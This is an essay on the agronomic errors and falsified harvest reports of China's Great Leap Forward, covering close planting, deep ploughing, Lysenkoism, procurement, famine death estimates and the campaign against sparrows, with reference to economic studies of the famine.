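Close planting required a large amount of seed. A farm that normally sowed 150 kilograms of wheat per hectare would have needed 1,500 kilograms to plant at ten times the density. Mao (1959), in *Intra Party Correspondence*, used a yield of 300 catties per mu, or 2,250 kilograms per hectare, as an example. At that yield, the farm would have needed two-thirds of its harvest for seed.

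Doubling the number of plants in a cereal field sown at moderate density also produces far fewer than twice as many ears. A wheat or rice plant with room to grow sends up side shoots, called tillers, which can carry their own ears, but a crowded plant may produce only one thin stem. Farmers who sow at moderate density already rely on tillers to fill the gaps between plants.

The harvest falls at higher densities. The top leaves take most of the light, and the leaves beneath them may use more sugar than they make. Crowded stems also fall over easily (lodging). Heavy manuring worsens this by making tall varieties taller and leafier. Grain lying on wet ground may rot or sprout before harvest. Fungal diseases such as rice blast also spread more easily. The damage shows late because seedlings live at first on food stored in the seed.

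### Digging up the subsoil

Chinese farmers usually ploughed 5 to 6 inches (13 to 15 centimetres) deep. The new orders generally required a foot or more, and Jones and Poleman mention cases of ten feet. According to propaganda, deep ploughing alone could raise yields up to fivefold. By the official figures Onoue cites, farms had deep-ploughed about 55 million hectares by the end of 1958, half of China's cultivated land.

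Machines for deep ploughing were scarce. In one county near Beijing, peasants prepared 66,000 acres (27,000 hectares) for winter wheat to a depth of 1.2 to 1.5 feet, mostly with spades, which meant turning at least 98 million cubic metres of soil. Assuming, for illustration, that each person could turn five cubic metres a day, this would have taken nearly 20 million days of work, or about 100 days for 200,000 people. The county also reported spreading 150 tons of fertilizer per acre, or almost 10 million tons in total. Officials announced that the fields would yield 15 tons of wheat per acre in 1959, about ten times the average in Denmark, then the highest in the world. Jones and Poleman do not report a harvest that matched this forecast.

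The digging also competed with other campaigns for labour. At its peak in the autumn of 1958, iron and steel making directly or indirectly employed 100 million people. Guangdong province sent seven million peasants, half its rural workforce, into the mountains to collect ore and coal, then hurried them home to finish the harvest and prepare the fields for the next crop.

Deep digging can damage a field because most of its fertility is near the surface. The top 15 centimetres or so contain most of the decayed plant matter, the microbes that release nutrients from it, and much of the nitrogen and phosphorus that roots can use. If workers mix 15 centimetres of good topsoil evenly through 45 centimetres of ground, they dilute it to a third. If they turn the whole depth upside down, seedlings start in subsoil. Manure can gradually improve the new surface, but the next crop has to grow in it first.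 In rice paddies, digging can also break through the dense layer under the mud, formed by years of ploughing and trampling, that keeps water from draining away.

A farm could have discovered all this in one season by ploughing some strips to the old depth. Instead, officials judged the methods by the 1958 harvest, which was good. In January 1959 the agriculture minister, Liao Luyan, attributed the harvest to putting politics first, the fervour of the masses and the eight-point charter. Onoue also gives the new methods more credit than the weather, though he admits the weather was very favourable. His estimate and Jones and Poleman's put the harvest 8 to 14 percent above that of 1957. More irrigation and good summer weather could account for such a gain, and much of the deep ploughing came too late to affect the 1958 crops.

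The belief in soaring yields also did harm beyond the deeply ploughed fields. Planners expected to need less land, so they reduced the area sown with grain in the autumn of 1958. They announced that within a few years China could grow food on a third of its farmland, plant trees on another third and leave the rest fallow. They meant to grow enough grain but overestimated how much each field would produce.

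### Did the idea come from Lysenko?

The journalist Jasper Becker gives Lysenko much of the blame in *Hungry Ghosts*, his history of the famine. According to a summary by Thayer Watkins, an economist at San José State University, Becker traces close planting to Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. The idea also suited Marxists, who expected members of the same class to support each other.

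Chinese scientists had access to Lysenko's doctrine that crowding was harmless. Between 1954 and 1957 the Chinese Academy of Sciences published 21 volumes of translations from the Soviet debate on species, and Chinese journals carried articles on the same dispute. Sukachev and others attacked Lysenko in this debate, so Chinese readers who followed it would also have met strong arguments against his theory. An official could have learned the doctrine from the translations, but they do not establish that the officials who set planting densities in 1958 had done so.

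Terentii Maltsev, a self-taught agronomist on a collective farm in western Siberia, provided a Soviet model for deep ploughing. In the 1950s he loosened his soil to about 40 or 50 centimetres once every few years. China's standard was similar, at a foot to a foot and a half every one to three years. However, Maltsev protected his soil by using a plough without the curved blade that turns the soil over, so the topsoil stayed on top. If Chinese officials were copying him, they adopted the depth without this protection.

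The historian Laurence Schneider doubts that imitation of the Soviet Union explains much. He notes that the party went on attacking and then rehabilitating scientists long after it had broken with Moscow, so the cause must lie partly in China. He points to Mao's hostility toward an educated elite with foreign ties, and concludes that without Lysenko the party "would have invented something like it on its own". Zuoyue Wang, reviewing Schneider's *Biology and Revolution in Twentieth-Century China* (2003), finds this reasoning convincing. The argument is strong on the persecution of scientists but weaker on close planting, because a government can distrust scientists without believing that crowded rice plants don't compete.

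Mao's own beliefs fill much of that gap. In 1949 he wrote that China could feed its people even if their number multiplied many times, and that under the party's leadership they could perform every kind of miracle. He was rejecting Malthus, as Lysenko had done, and both men drew on Marx and Engels. But Mao was writing about people and production, and his conclusion that more labour could always bring more grain didn't depend on a theory of plants. Chinese conditions encouraged the same conclusion, because the country had little farmland and many workers, and its farmers had long raised yields through extra labour. Kang Sheng, one of Mao's lieutenants, went further in 1958, declaring that "science is simply acting daringly", a remark Perry Link quotes in *‘Plant less, produce more, harvest less’*.

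The Great Leap was also a deliberate departure from Soviet practice. In *A Revolution Across Art and Science*, Ho and Schmalzer (2026) describe how Soviet advisers had favoured trained experts working under party control, whereas during the Leap peasants and workers were invited to produce knowledge themselves. They estimate that the famine killed thirty million people, but they ask readers to take the period's experiments seriously, with sympathy as well as scepticism. Peasants in Guangxi made an insecticide from local plants, for example, and the biogas digesters that villagers began building during the Leap remained in use for decades.

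Peasants' knowledge could have prevented much of the damage. A man who had transplanted rice for forty years knew roughly how closely to plant it, and asking him would have been an easy and fairly reliable way to correct errors. Schmalzer describes a Chinese practice of trying a policy in one place and extending it if it worked, but she also cites the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's finding that during the Great Leap Forward officials imposed national models whether or not they suited local conditions. Publications praised peasants' practical knowledge, but officials then gave peasants orders that contradicted it.

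The best-documented effect of Lysenkoism in China is the damage to teaching between 1950 and 1956. Officials drove out Li and banned genetics, and a student who entered an agricultural college in 1952 could graduate in 1956 having learned Michurinist biology as fact. Lysenko's theory probably also made close planting sound scientific to some of the people who ordered it. But Mao's impatience and the competition among local officials better explain why the orders became so extreme in 1958, two years after Lysenkoism's monopoly ended, than Lysenkoism does.

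### Ploughs on the wall

One bad farming policy had recently failed because peasants ignored it. Marc Andre Matten, a historian of China, describes a two-wheeled, double-bladed plough based on a Soviet design. In 1956 Mao wanted farms to have six million of them within three to five years, and factories made 1.7 million that year. The plough suited sandy or light clay soils but not terraces and small plots. It was also expensive and hard for peasants to use, and many farmers hung theirs on the wall.

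Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Liu Shaoqi, another senior leader, cited the plough as an example of unrealistic planning. For a while the system worked as it should. Farmers stopped using a tool that failed, and leaders in Beijing heard about it. Then the Anti-Rightist Campaign strengthened Mao's position and forced Zhou to retreat. Early in 1958 Mao began a campaign to "restore the reputation" of the plough, although it worked no better on terraces than before.

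Planting orders were harder to ignore, but a work team could plant its seedlings at the required density beside the road, where inspectors passed, and space them normally farther away. Nobody knows how common this was, since teams that deceived inspectors were unlikely to record it. Doubts about the orders were widespread enough to reach Mao.

On 29 April 1959 Mao wrote to party officials at every level, from the provinces down to the production teams. He told them to ignore the production targets in instructions from above and consider what was practical. If a mu had produced 300 catties the year before, he wrote, another 100 or 200 would be very good, and talk of 800 or 1,200 was bragging. He rejected the claim that closer planting was always better and blamed it on young officials and some higher organizations that lacked experience. He noted that older and middle-aged people doubted the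 claim, and he wanted each team to bring them together with the young officials to agree on a suitable density. He called rigid orders from above "not only useless, but also very harmful". Provinces could suggest a range, he wrote, and after some years of experience they could work out better standards for each climate, soil and crop.

This advice was sound and close to what an agronomist might have told Mao in 1957. He also admitted that pressure from above had produced many of the false reports, but did not mention his own part in creating that pressure. He reversed the plan to farm less land and called for three years of extensive planting.

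But the letter came late in the farming year. By Mao's account, peasants in the south were already transplanting rice. The winter wheat had been in the ground since autumn, in fields that officials had ordered people to dig deep and sow thickly, and the letter could not undo that. Mao also kept the charter. *Eight-Point Charter of Agriculture (1958)*, a page on Chinese propaganda art, reproduces a 1959 poster calling for "rational close planting". The added word "rational" let local officials plant less densely without admitting that the earlier order had been wrong.

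Onoue finds that the government in effect suspended both close planting and deep ploughing in 1959, but that its corrections that year came too late. At a meeting in Lushan that summer, Mao attacked critics of the Leap, and honest reporting became dangerous again. The government began restoring the old ways of farming across the country only in late 1960, when it told officials to consult veteran farmers.

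## Inflated harvest reports and what Beijing knew

The false reports that Mao complained about in April 1959 had begun with the previous summer's wheat harvest. On 8 June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan province announced a yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. That was roughly four times the average yield in Denmark, which was the highest in the world.

People called such a feat a "sputnik", after the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous October, and officials elsewhere hurried to report their own. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists some of the records that followed.

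| Date in 1958 | Province | Crop | Jin per mu | Tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Henan | Wheat | 2,015 | 15 |
| 18 June | Hubei | Wheat | 4,353 | 33 |
| 30 June | Hebei | Wheat | 5,103 | 38 |
| 22 September | Qinghai | Wheat | 8,585 | 64 |
| 12 July | Fujian | Rice | 3,275 | 25 |
| 5 September | Guangdong | Rice | 60,437 | 453 |

The Guangdong claim comes to 45 kilograms of rice per square metre, enough to cover the field about 8 centimetres deep.

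Visitors could see some of these fields. Local officials usually prepared them by moving nearly ripe rice from many plots into one just before inspectors or photographers came. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in his memoirs that officials in Hubei moved rice from distant fields to the route Mao would travel and set up electric fans to keep the crowded plants from rotting. Leaders from Beijing toured the countryside regularly, but local officials staged most of what they saw.

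### From the commune to the capital

Exaggerated provincial totals did more harm than absurd claims about single fields, because planners used the totals. Fan and colleagues compare the harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later estimates. All of them exaggerated. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13 percent. Sichuan reported twice its harvest, and Shandong reported 50 million tonnes after harvesting about 12 million, an overstatement of 308 percent. Together, the 22 provinces reported 417 million tonnes, against an estimated harvest of 186 million.

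Some of the figures look suspicious even before they are compared with later estimates. Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu each reported exactly 22.5 million tonnes, and Sichuan and Hunan each reported 45 million. Four separate harvests are very unlikely to be equal, so these provinces were probably reporting a target or each other's numbers.

Beijing treated the reports with some scepticism. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao a national estimate of 425 million tonnes, which explicitly allowed for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million. If Tan was working from provincial totals like those above, he can't have reduced them very much.

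### Three decisions

Procurement depended on these numbers. From 1955 to 1957 the state set each farm's deliveries for three years at a time, based on its past yields. In 1958 it began basing them on the harvest it expected in the coming year. The state normally took nearly 30 percent of the grain. Thirty percent of Shandong's reported 1958 harvest would have been 15 million tonnes, more than the province's entire actual harvest.

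Officials never collected on that scale, but they collected far too much. In 1959 the harvest fell by 15 percent, but procurement rose by at least 10 percent. Bernstein's review of a collection of party documents, *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (2013), puts the state's share that season at 39.7 percent of the crop. After selling some grain back to the countryside, the state still kept 28 percent, also a record.

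China's net grain exports also rose, from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959, the highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. They were still 2.7 million in 1960, the worst year of the famine. Party propagandists later blamed debts to the Soviet Union, but Fan and colleagues point out that the pressure to repay them came only after 1961.

The third decision was to sow less grain, which Mao had proposed because he worried about a surplus. The area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. At the average yield of 1958, those 12 million hectares would have produced about 19 million tonnes, several times as much as China exported in 1959. The true loss was probably smaller, since farms tend to give up their poorer land first.

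### Why nobody sent the true figure

Provincial leaders had just seen cautious colleagues punished. Early in 1958 Mao attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, for "rightist conservatism", and both had to confess their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the party leader in Henan, lost his post for doubting Mao's policies, and a Henan commune announced the first record harvest. Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the Leap, was promoted to the Politburo.

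China had closed its private grain markets in 1953, so Beijing could not detect a shortage from rising food prices, as governments often can. Newspapers were reporting supposed record harvests, known as "sputniks". The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices of its own and relied on local bureaus, which answered to the same local leaders whose figures needed checking. Its director, Xue Muqiao, later recalled advising the heads of the provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them. Some accurate figures therefore probably survived in provincial offices while planners in the capital used false ones.

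### The yes man

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Canice Prendergast (1993) explains why a sensible superior may end up surrounded by people who agree with him. He considers a firm that wants its workers to find something out but cannot objectively measure how well they have done it. The boss can only compare a worker's answer with his own rough idea of the truth. This gives the worker a reason to do some research, since a careful answer is more likely than a wild guess to be close to the boss's, but also a reason to find out what the boss thinks.

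Suppose an inspector measures a yield of 2 tonnes per hectare, and his superior believes it is 4. The inspector reports 3, halfway between the two. A superior who knows that inspectors do this can work back from the report and his own estimate to the true figure of 2.

But the inspector has to guess his superior's opinion. If he guesses 5, he reports 3.5, and the superior infers 3. If he guesses 3, he reports 2.5, and the superior infers 1. Over many reports the errors cancel, so the superior is not misled on average, but he learns less from each report than from an honest one.

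Chinese harvest figures passed through several levels of government. If a commune, a county and a province each move the number halfway toward 4, a harvest of 2 is reported as 3, then 3.5, then 3.75. A minister who assumes that only one level inflated the figure would correct it to 3.5, still far above the real harvest. Tan's guaranteed minimum, nearly twice the real harvest, could have come from a mistake of this sort.

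The model leaves out some of what went wrong in 1958. In it, an inspector never reports more than he thinks his superior believes, but Chinese officials were competing with each other and soon reported harvests larger than Beijing had expected. In *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson points out another gap. The boss in Prendergast's model should hide his opinion until the reports are in, but real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain, as Mao certainly did.

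Economists have since looked for remedies for this kind of misreporting. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a suitably designed contract can make a worker both diligent and truthful. Such a contract is little help where the penalty for a disappointing answer is a political label, because no contract governs that penalty. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, find that when a project is expensive, the person paying for advice does best to commit to ignoring extreme recommendations. A ministry that had refused in advance to count any yield above, say, 5 tonnes per hectare would have removed much of the incentive to report "sputniks", as record harvests were called.

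It is harder to explain why Mao, who had grown up on a farm, discounted the reports so little. Fan and colleagues suggest wishful thinking, and add that he thought some competition in sputniks was good for morale. In Bénabou's model in *Groupthink*, such thinking spreads when denying bad news harms other people, because the more people stand to suffer from their colleagues' illusions, the less they want to look at the facts. A county official whose superiors had committed him to an impossible delivery was in a position much like this.

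### Lushan

For some months the leadership tried to correct itself. Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), describes how in late autumn 1958 Mao condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, though he recognized that they had done so for fear of being called rightists. In April 1959 he wrote a letter against bragging and rigid orders.

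In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi, where many expected the corrections to continue. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticizing the excesses of the Leap and the false reports of high yields. The letter did not mention famine, and much of it repeated complaints Mao had made himself. But according to China Matters' *Great Leap Forward from Myth to History* (2012), Mao saw a plot by men who might attack his reputation as Khrushchev had attacked Stalin's. He turned on Peng, with the backing of Zhou Enlai and most other senior leaders.

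The purge that followed went far beyond the army. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959–60 and admitted in 1961 that 70 percent of the labels had been wrong. Mao revived the policies he had condemned the previous autumn and promoted the new campaign into the spring of 1960.

An official who had overstated his harvest owed the state grain that didn't exist. He could admit this and be labeled a rightist, or claim that peasants were hiding the grain. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, leaders had commune officials beaten to make them find the supposedly hidden grain, and these officials went home and tortured villagers. One commune's party secretary announced that any official who took no part in the beatings was a rightist. Death rates in that commune ranged from 20 to 50 percent.

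Local authorities also opened and withheld letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders. Bernstein counts six such cases in the documents. A county secretary in Guizhou had the police hold back 100 letters. In one of them, a man in the county's propaganda department wrote to Mao about exaggerated harvests and mass starvation. His superiors had him publicly humiliated and sent him to hard labour.

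### Testing what each level knew

Beijing may never have received the true harvest figures from the provinces, or it may have known them and carried on anyway. There is no direct way to know what officials believed in 1959, so Fan and colleagues looked at what those officials did with the grain.

Their test relies on the division of control over grain between Beijing and the provinces. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent to other provinces and abroad. From 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the remainder to sell back to hungry villages, and they could draw on local granaries without telling Beijing. If Beijing knew which provinces were starving, it should have taken less grain from them, and if provincial leaders knew, they should have sold more back to the villages.

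The data cover 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. Fan and colleagues measure the famine's severity in four ways: the fall in grain output, official death rates, the number of survivors born in each year, and child deaths that some 460,000 women reported in a 1988 survey. They then estimate how transfers and resales varied with severity in each year. These are the results for the fall in output, in tonnes of grain per tonne of harvest lost.

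| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province | Change in grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −0.28 | +0.22 |
| 1956 | −0.29 | +0.26 |
| 1958 | none detectable | +0.13 |
| 1959 | none detectable | +0.15 |
| 1960 | none detectable | +0.11 |
| 1961 | −0.12 | +0.05 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests in several provinces, Beijing took less grain from the places that had lost most. It did not do this in 1959 or 1960, and resumed only in 1961. Provincial officials sold extra grain back to the hardest-hit places throughout these years. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine at least two years before Beijing acted on it, and that false reports had kept Beijing unaware.

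The pattern in the grain is fairly convincing, but inferring what Beijing knew from what it did is less so. That inference assumes that leaders who knew of a famine would have relieved it. They had done so after floods, but nobody was to blame for a flood, and admitting to hunger in 1959 meant admitting that Peng's criticism had some merit. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao could not have accepted millions of peasant deaths, because peasants were the party's base and he reversed course in the end. They also mention in a footnote that a few reports of shortages did reach Beijing in 1959. The central government told local officials to find a solution, and some months later they replied that the problem was under control.

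They find the reduction in sown area especially hard to explain except by ignorance. The planners cut the autumn sowing in 1958, which is good evidence that Mao believed there was a surplus at the time. By the following April he was calling for more planting, so the cut is weak evidence of what he believed after Lushan.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, offer another reason why Beijing did not respond. The government set each region's deliveries in advance, based on past production, and could not easily change them when a harvest fell short. By this account, Beijing might have taken too much from the worst-hit provinces even if every official had been honest. Fan and colleagues reply that the system had adjusted well enough in 1954, when Hubei's procurement fell from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and the province received 0.45 million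 tonnes from elsewhere.

The measurements also have problems. Sending grain out of a province can cause deaths there, so a link between large transfers and high death rates in 1959 does not necessarily show that anyone was ignorant. The fall in output is a safer measure here, but it relies on harvest figures that statisticians recalculated after the famine. Meng and colleagues distrusted the official figures and estimated production from weather, land and population instead. The official death rates give only weak evidence that extra grain was resold in 1959, and that evidence disappears once the estimate accounts for how radical each province was.

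Meng and colleagues also note that the central government blamed local leaders for misleading it. That explanation suited the central government, though it may still be true.

### What Mao had been told

Reports of hunger began before the first "sputnik" harvest claims. On 25 April 1958 the Central Committee's office circulated a summary of telephone reports describing severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In one county in Gansu, 795 people had already died of oedema, the swelling that comes with starvation. Mao knew that people were starving, whatever he believed about the harvest. That October he expressed concern about 40,000 deaths from hunger in Yunnan, and in the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk.

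The historian Frank Dikötter goes further in "Mao's Great Leap to Famine" (International Herald Tribune, 2010), arguing that Mao received many reports of the horror, understood them and pressed for still more grain. His best-known evidence is the record of a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, where Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain. Mao also said, "It is better to let half the people die", so that the other half could eat their fill.

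Several scholars reject Dikötter's reading of the second remark. Schmalzer shows that Mao made it while discussing industrial planning, directly after saying that spreading resources evenly would ruin the Leap. The historian Anthony Garnaut concludes that the "people" Mao was ready to sacrifice were large industrial projects, and he supplies a phrase missing from the published version that makes this clearer. Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist who wrote a long history of the famine, has disputed that Mao made the remark at all. Bernstein calls it Mao's most damning statement on starvation but reads it as an example of Mao's habitual hyperbole. He thinks it may still have inspired officials to press procurement until people died. Soon afterwards, a poster in Shandong announced that Chairman Mao had ordered half the population to starve.

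Garnaut's reading seems the most likely, and it rules out only the most quotable piece of Dikötter's evidence. Mao's remark about taking a third of the harvest is still hard to explain away, because a third was somewhat more than the state had usually taken and Mao was judging the limit by the risk of rebellion.

In *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda (2011) criticizes Dikötter's book more broadly as weak on context and unreliable with data, and adds that its own narrative chapters could support the view that Beijing took a long time to grasp the scale of the disaster. Yang also holds Mao's policies mainly responsible, but he puts more weight on the government's inability to correct itself, writing that "a system without a corrective mechanism is the most dangerous of all systems". In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) uses county data to dispute that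 responsibility lay squarely with Mao and the leadership, although he finds that their zeal added significantly to the deaths. By contrast, Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from the archives that the Leap's failure was quickly evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. Schmalzer sees a growing consensus that the top leaders knew of the crisis and chose to continue.

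Much of this disagreement arises because the accounts describe what Mao knew at different dates. In the autumn of 1958 he believed the harvest was enormous, or he would not have cut the sowing. By April 1959 he knew that many of the reports were false and that millions of people were short of food. After Lushan he probably did not know how many were dying, because he had made it dangerous to tell him. Bernstein concluded in 2006 that Mao wilfully ignored what the first phase of the Leap had taught him. This fits the evidence better than either plain ignorance or a decision to let millions starve.

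In the spring of 1960 Mao again expressed concern about abnormal deaths but did not press officials to stop them. In October a report from Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, shocked him. About a million people had died there of hunger and violence while local leaders hid the deaths and kept refugees from leaving. Mao blamed class enemies among the lower officials and ordered investigations across the country. He also asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi spent two months in his home province of Hunan early in 1961 and came back convinced that the famine was real and widespread. Beijing cut procurement and bought 5.8 million tonnes of grain abroad that year.

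## How many famine deaths bad agronomy caused

Estimates of the famine's death toll run from 16.5 million to 45 million. False beliefs about crops and pests caused only some of these deaths. Working out how many requires explaining first why the harvest fell, and then why so many people died with a harvest of that size.

The demographer Ansley Coale published the lowest figure in 1981, and others soon published higher ones. Lin and Yang's 1998 paper, *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, lists estimates of at least 23 million by John Aird, 23 million by Peng Xizhe, and 30 million for 1958–62 by Basil Ashton and colleagues. The figure of 45 million comes from Dikötter's 2010 book.

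The estimates differ because excess deaths are total deaths minus the number expected at a normal death rate, and both figures are uncertain. Officials failed to register many deaths, so demographers have to reconstruct the total from later evidence. Ashton's group combined registration data with the censuses of 1964 and 1982, but a child born in 1959 who died in 1960 might appear in neither the registers nor a census. Researchers also have to choose the normal death rate. China's had been falling during the 1950s, so one researcher may compare 1960 with 1957 and another with the lower rate that China would probably have reached by 1960. In a population of about 640 million, changing the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand people a year changes a three-year total by nearly 2 million.

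The choice of records matters even more. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the campaign against sparrows, finds that the death rate in 1960 was about twice the 1957 rate in provincial records and about three times the 1957 rate in county records. If the 1957 rate was 11 per thousand, the provincial records imply 7 million excess deaths in 1960 and the county records imply 14 million. The county records leave out the cities, which may explain part of the gap.

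Ashton's group also estimated that 33 million births were lost or postponed. Some accounts add these to the deaths as "population loss", which is one reason some totals are very large. For rough arithmetic, 30 million deaths is a reasonable middle figure.

### Why the harvest fell

Lin and Yang complain that scholars kept confusing the causes of the poor harvests with the causes of the famine. They follow the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that people can starve even when the food supply has not fallen, because they have lost the means to get food. In China, output did fall severely. According to official figures, the grain harvest was 200 million tonnes in 1958, 170 million in 1959, 144 million in 1960 and 148 million in 1961.

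Several things had gone wrong at once. About 41 million workers, a fifth of the farm labour force, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958, and Lin and Yang note that they were usually the best workers. Planners cut the area sown because they believed there was a grain glut. The weather was also bad, and for a long time the government called it the main cause. Natural disasters hit about 15 percent of the sown area in 1959–61, twice the share in the previous three years. But they also hit 13 percent in 1962 and 1963, when the harvest was recovering.

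Lin proposed his own explanation in 1990. Until 1958 a peasant could in principle leave a cooperative, and the threat that hard workers would leave discouraged others from shirking. The communes removed that threat by making membership compulsory. Productivity then stayed low for twenty years, which fits Lin's theory better than it fits any cause that ended in 1961.

Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang's *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), the best-known attempt to measure these causes together, attributes 61 percent of the fall in output to excessive procurement and the diversion of resources from farming to industry. Procurement reduced output as well as rural food supplies because peasants who had lost their grain in the autumn were too weak to work properly the following year.

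An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, an earlier version of the study, describe the data and method. They used provincial statistics and added a survey of local archives and agricultural experts. From these they estimated a production function, an equation that predicts the harvest from what went into it. In simplified form,

log(harvest) = *a* + *b*₁ log(land) + *b*₂ log(labour) + … + error.

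Each *b* measures how strongly the harvest depends on one input, and is estimated from differences between provinces and years. Multiplying each *b* by the change in its input gives that input's contribution to the fall in the harvest. If *b*₂ were 0.5, for example, losing 20 percent of the labour would reduce the harvest by roughly 10 percent. Besides the usual inputs, An and colleagues included the workers' nutrition, the weather, the size of the collectives, the right to leave them, and how many people ate in communal kitchens.

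In this earlier version, excessive procurement accounted for 51.7 percent of the fall in output and diverted resources for 28.6 percent. Communal kitchens, which wasted food after the harvest and left people hungry at planting time, accounted for 17.5 percent, and weather for 16.2 percent. Greater use of modern inputs offset 15.8 percent. The size of the collectives and the loss of the right to leave had only a minor effect, contrary to Lin's theory. The first two shares total about 80 percent here but 61 percent in the published article. A change that large is a good reason to treat every share as approximate.

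The list of measured factors omits planting density and ploughing depth. If close planting ruined a province's rice, the equation would leave the loss in the error term or attribute it to a measured factor that was common in the same places, most obviously communal kitchens. A provincial leader who pushed everyone into communal kitchens probably also pushed them to plough deeper, so deep ploughing may account for part of the 17.5 percent attributed to the kitchens.

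### Hunger where the land was good

Even the poor harvests contained enough food to prevent mass starvation. Meng and colleagues calculate that after procurement the countryside still had, on average, almost three times as much food as it needed to avoid high mortality. They chose assumptions that would understate the supply, so the true margin may have been wider. Average supply therefore cannot explain the famine, and the grain must not have been where people needed it.

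Meng and colleagues then found that death rates in the famine years were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person. This was not true in other years. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, the researchers checked the pattern at county level, using the 1990 census to count survivors born around the time of the famine. Counties with better soil and weather for grain had fewer of these survivors.

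They blame the quotas that the state had fixed in advance, which took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose officials expect one county to harvest 480 kilograms of grain per person and another 360, and they want to leave 300 in each. The first county owes 180 kilograms and the second owes 60. Both harvests then fall by a quarter. The first county brings in 360, delivers 180 and keeps 180. The second brings in 270, delivers 60 and keeps 210, so the county with the better harvest has less to eat.

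In a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths to these rigid quotas. They acknowledge that other causes could explain much of the death toll.

Kasahara and Li (2017), in *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, use county death rates and harvests for 1953 to 1965. They find that deaths rose steeply once a county's average food supply fell below 1,800 calories per person per day. Someone living only on grain would need about 190 kilograms a year to reach that level, so the first county in the example above would fall below it and the second would not. An adult can survive on less than 1,800 calories, so food must also have been shared unequally within counties for deaths to rise at that average.

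Kasahara and Li estimated how the state set procurement and how deaths depended on the food that remained. They used these estimates to ask how many excess deaths there would have been in 1960 if one factor had stayed as it was in 1957.

| Kept as in 1957 | Reduction in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest procured | 60% |
| Grain output | 46% |
| Rules for setting procurement | 29% |
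| Grain exports | 12% |
| Weather | 10% |

Exports had a fifth as much effect as higher procurement rates. To isolate the effect of exports, Kasahara and Li compared counties that specialized in different crops, since a rise in rice exports took most from the counties that grew rice. China exported 9.6 million tonnes of grain during the Leap, which by their calculation would have met the needs of between 16.7 and 38.9 million people for three years. If the hungriest fifth of counties had supplied no exports and the rest had made up the difference, excess deaths would have been about 8 percent lower.

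Crowded rice, buried topsoil and insects could all have reduced the 1959 harvest. If Kasahara and Li are right, all the losses in that harvest together explain 46 percent of the following year's deaths.

### The war on sparrows

Economists have measured the effect of one agronomic error, the campaign against sparrows, fairly directly. In 1955, while the government was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao that sparrows ate their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate within seven years. The list also included rats, flies and mosquitoes, because they spread disease.

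Sparrows do eat grain, as the farmers said, but they also eat insects. Insects make up a large part of their diet in spring and summer, and can make up 70 to 80 percent of what chicks eat. Zhu Xi, a well-known biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected to the plan to exterminate the birds. He said that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried the same thing in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to bring sparrows back from abroad, and that cities in the United States and Australia had imported sparrows to control insects. He asked for more research before the government decided. Other scientists also objected, but Mao went ahead with the plan.

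Mao pressed the campaign against sparrows at repeated meetings from March to May 1958. Local governments organized teams that pulled down nests, smashed eggs and killed chicks. People shot at the birds with slingshots and beat pots and pans to keep them from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. Some sparrows took refuge in the Polish embassy in Beijing. The embassy refused to let people in to drive the birds out, so a crowd surrounded the building and drummed for two days, and embassy staff cleared away the dead birds with shovels.

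Salvador (2023) cites an estimate that 800,000 sparrows were killed in Beijing in three days, and thinks the national total was several hundred million. Frank and colleagues give about two billion, but that number relies on reports from officials who had good reason to exaggerate. Researchers view it with considerable scepticism, according to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), an interview with Frank's co-author Shaoda Wang. Whichever estimate is closer, sparrows became very rare.

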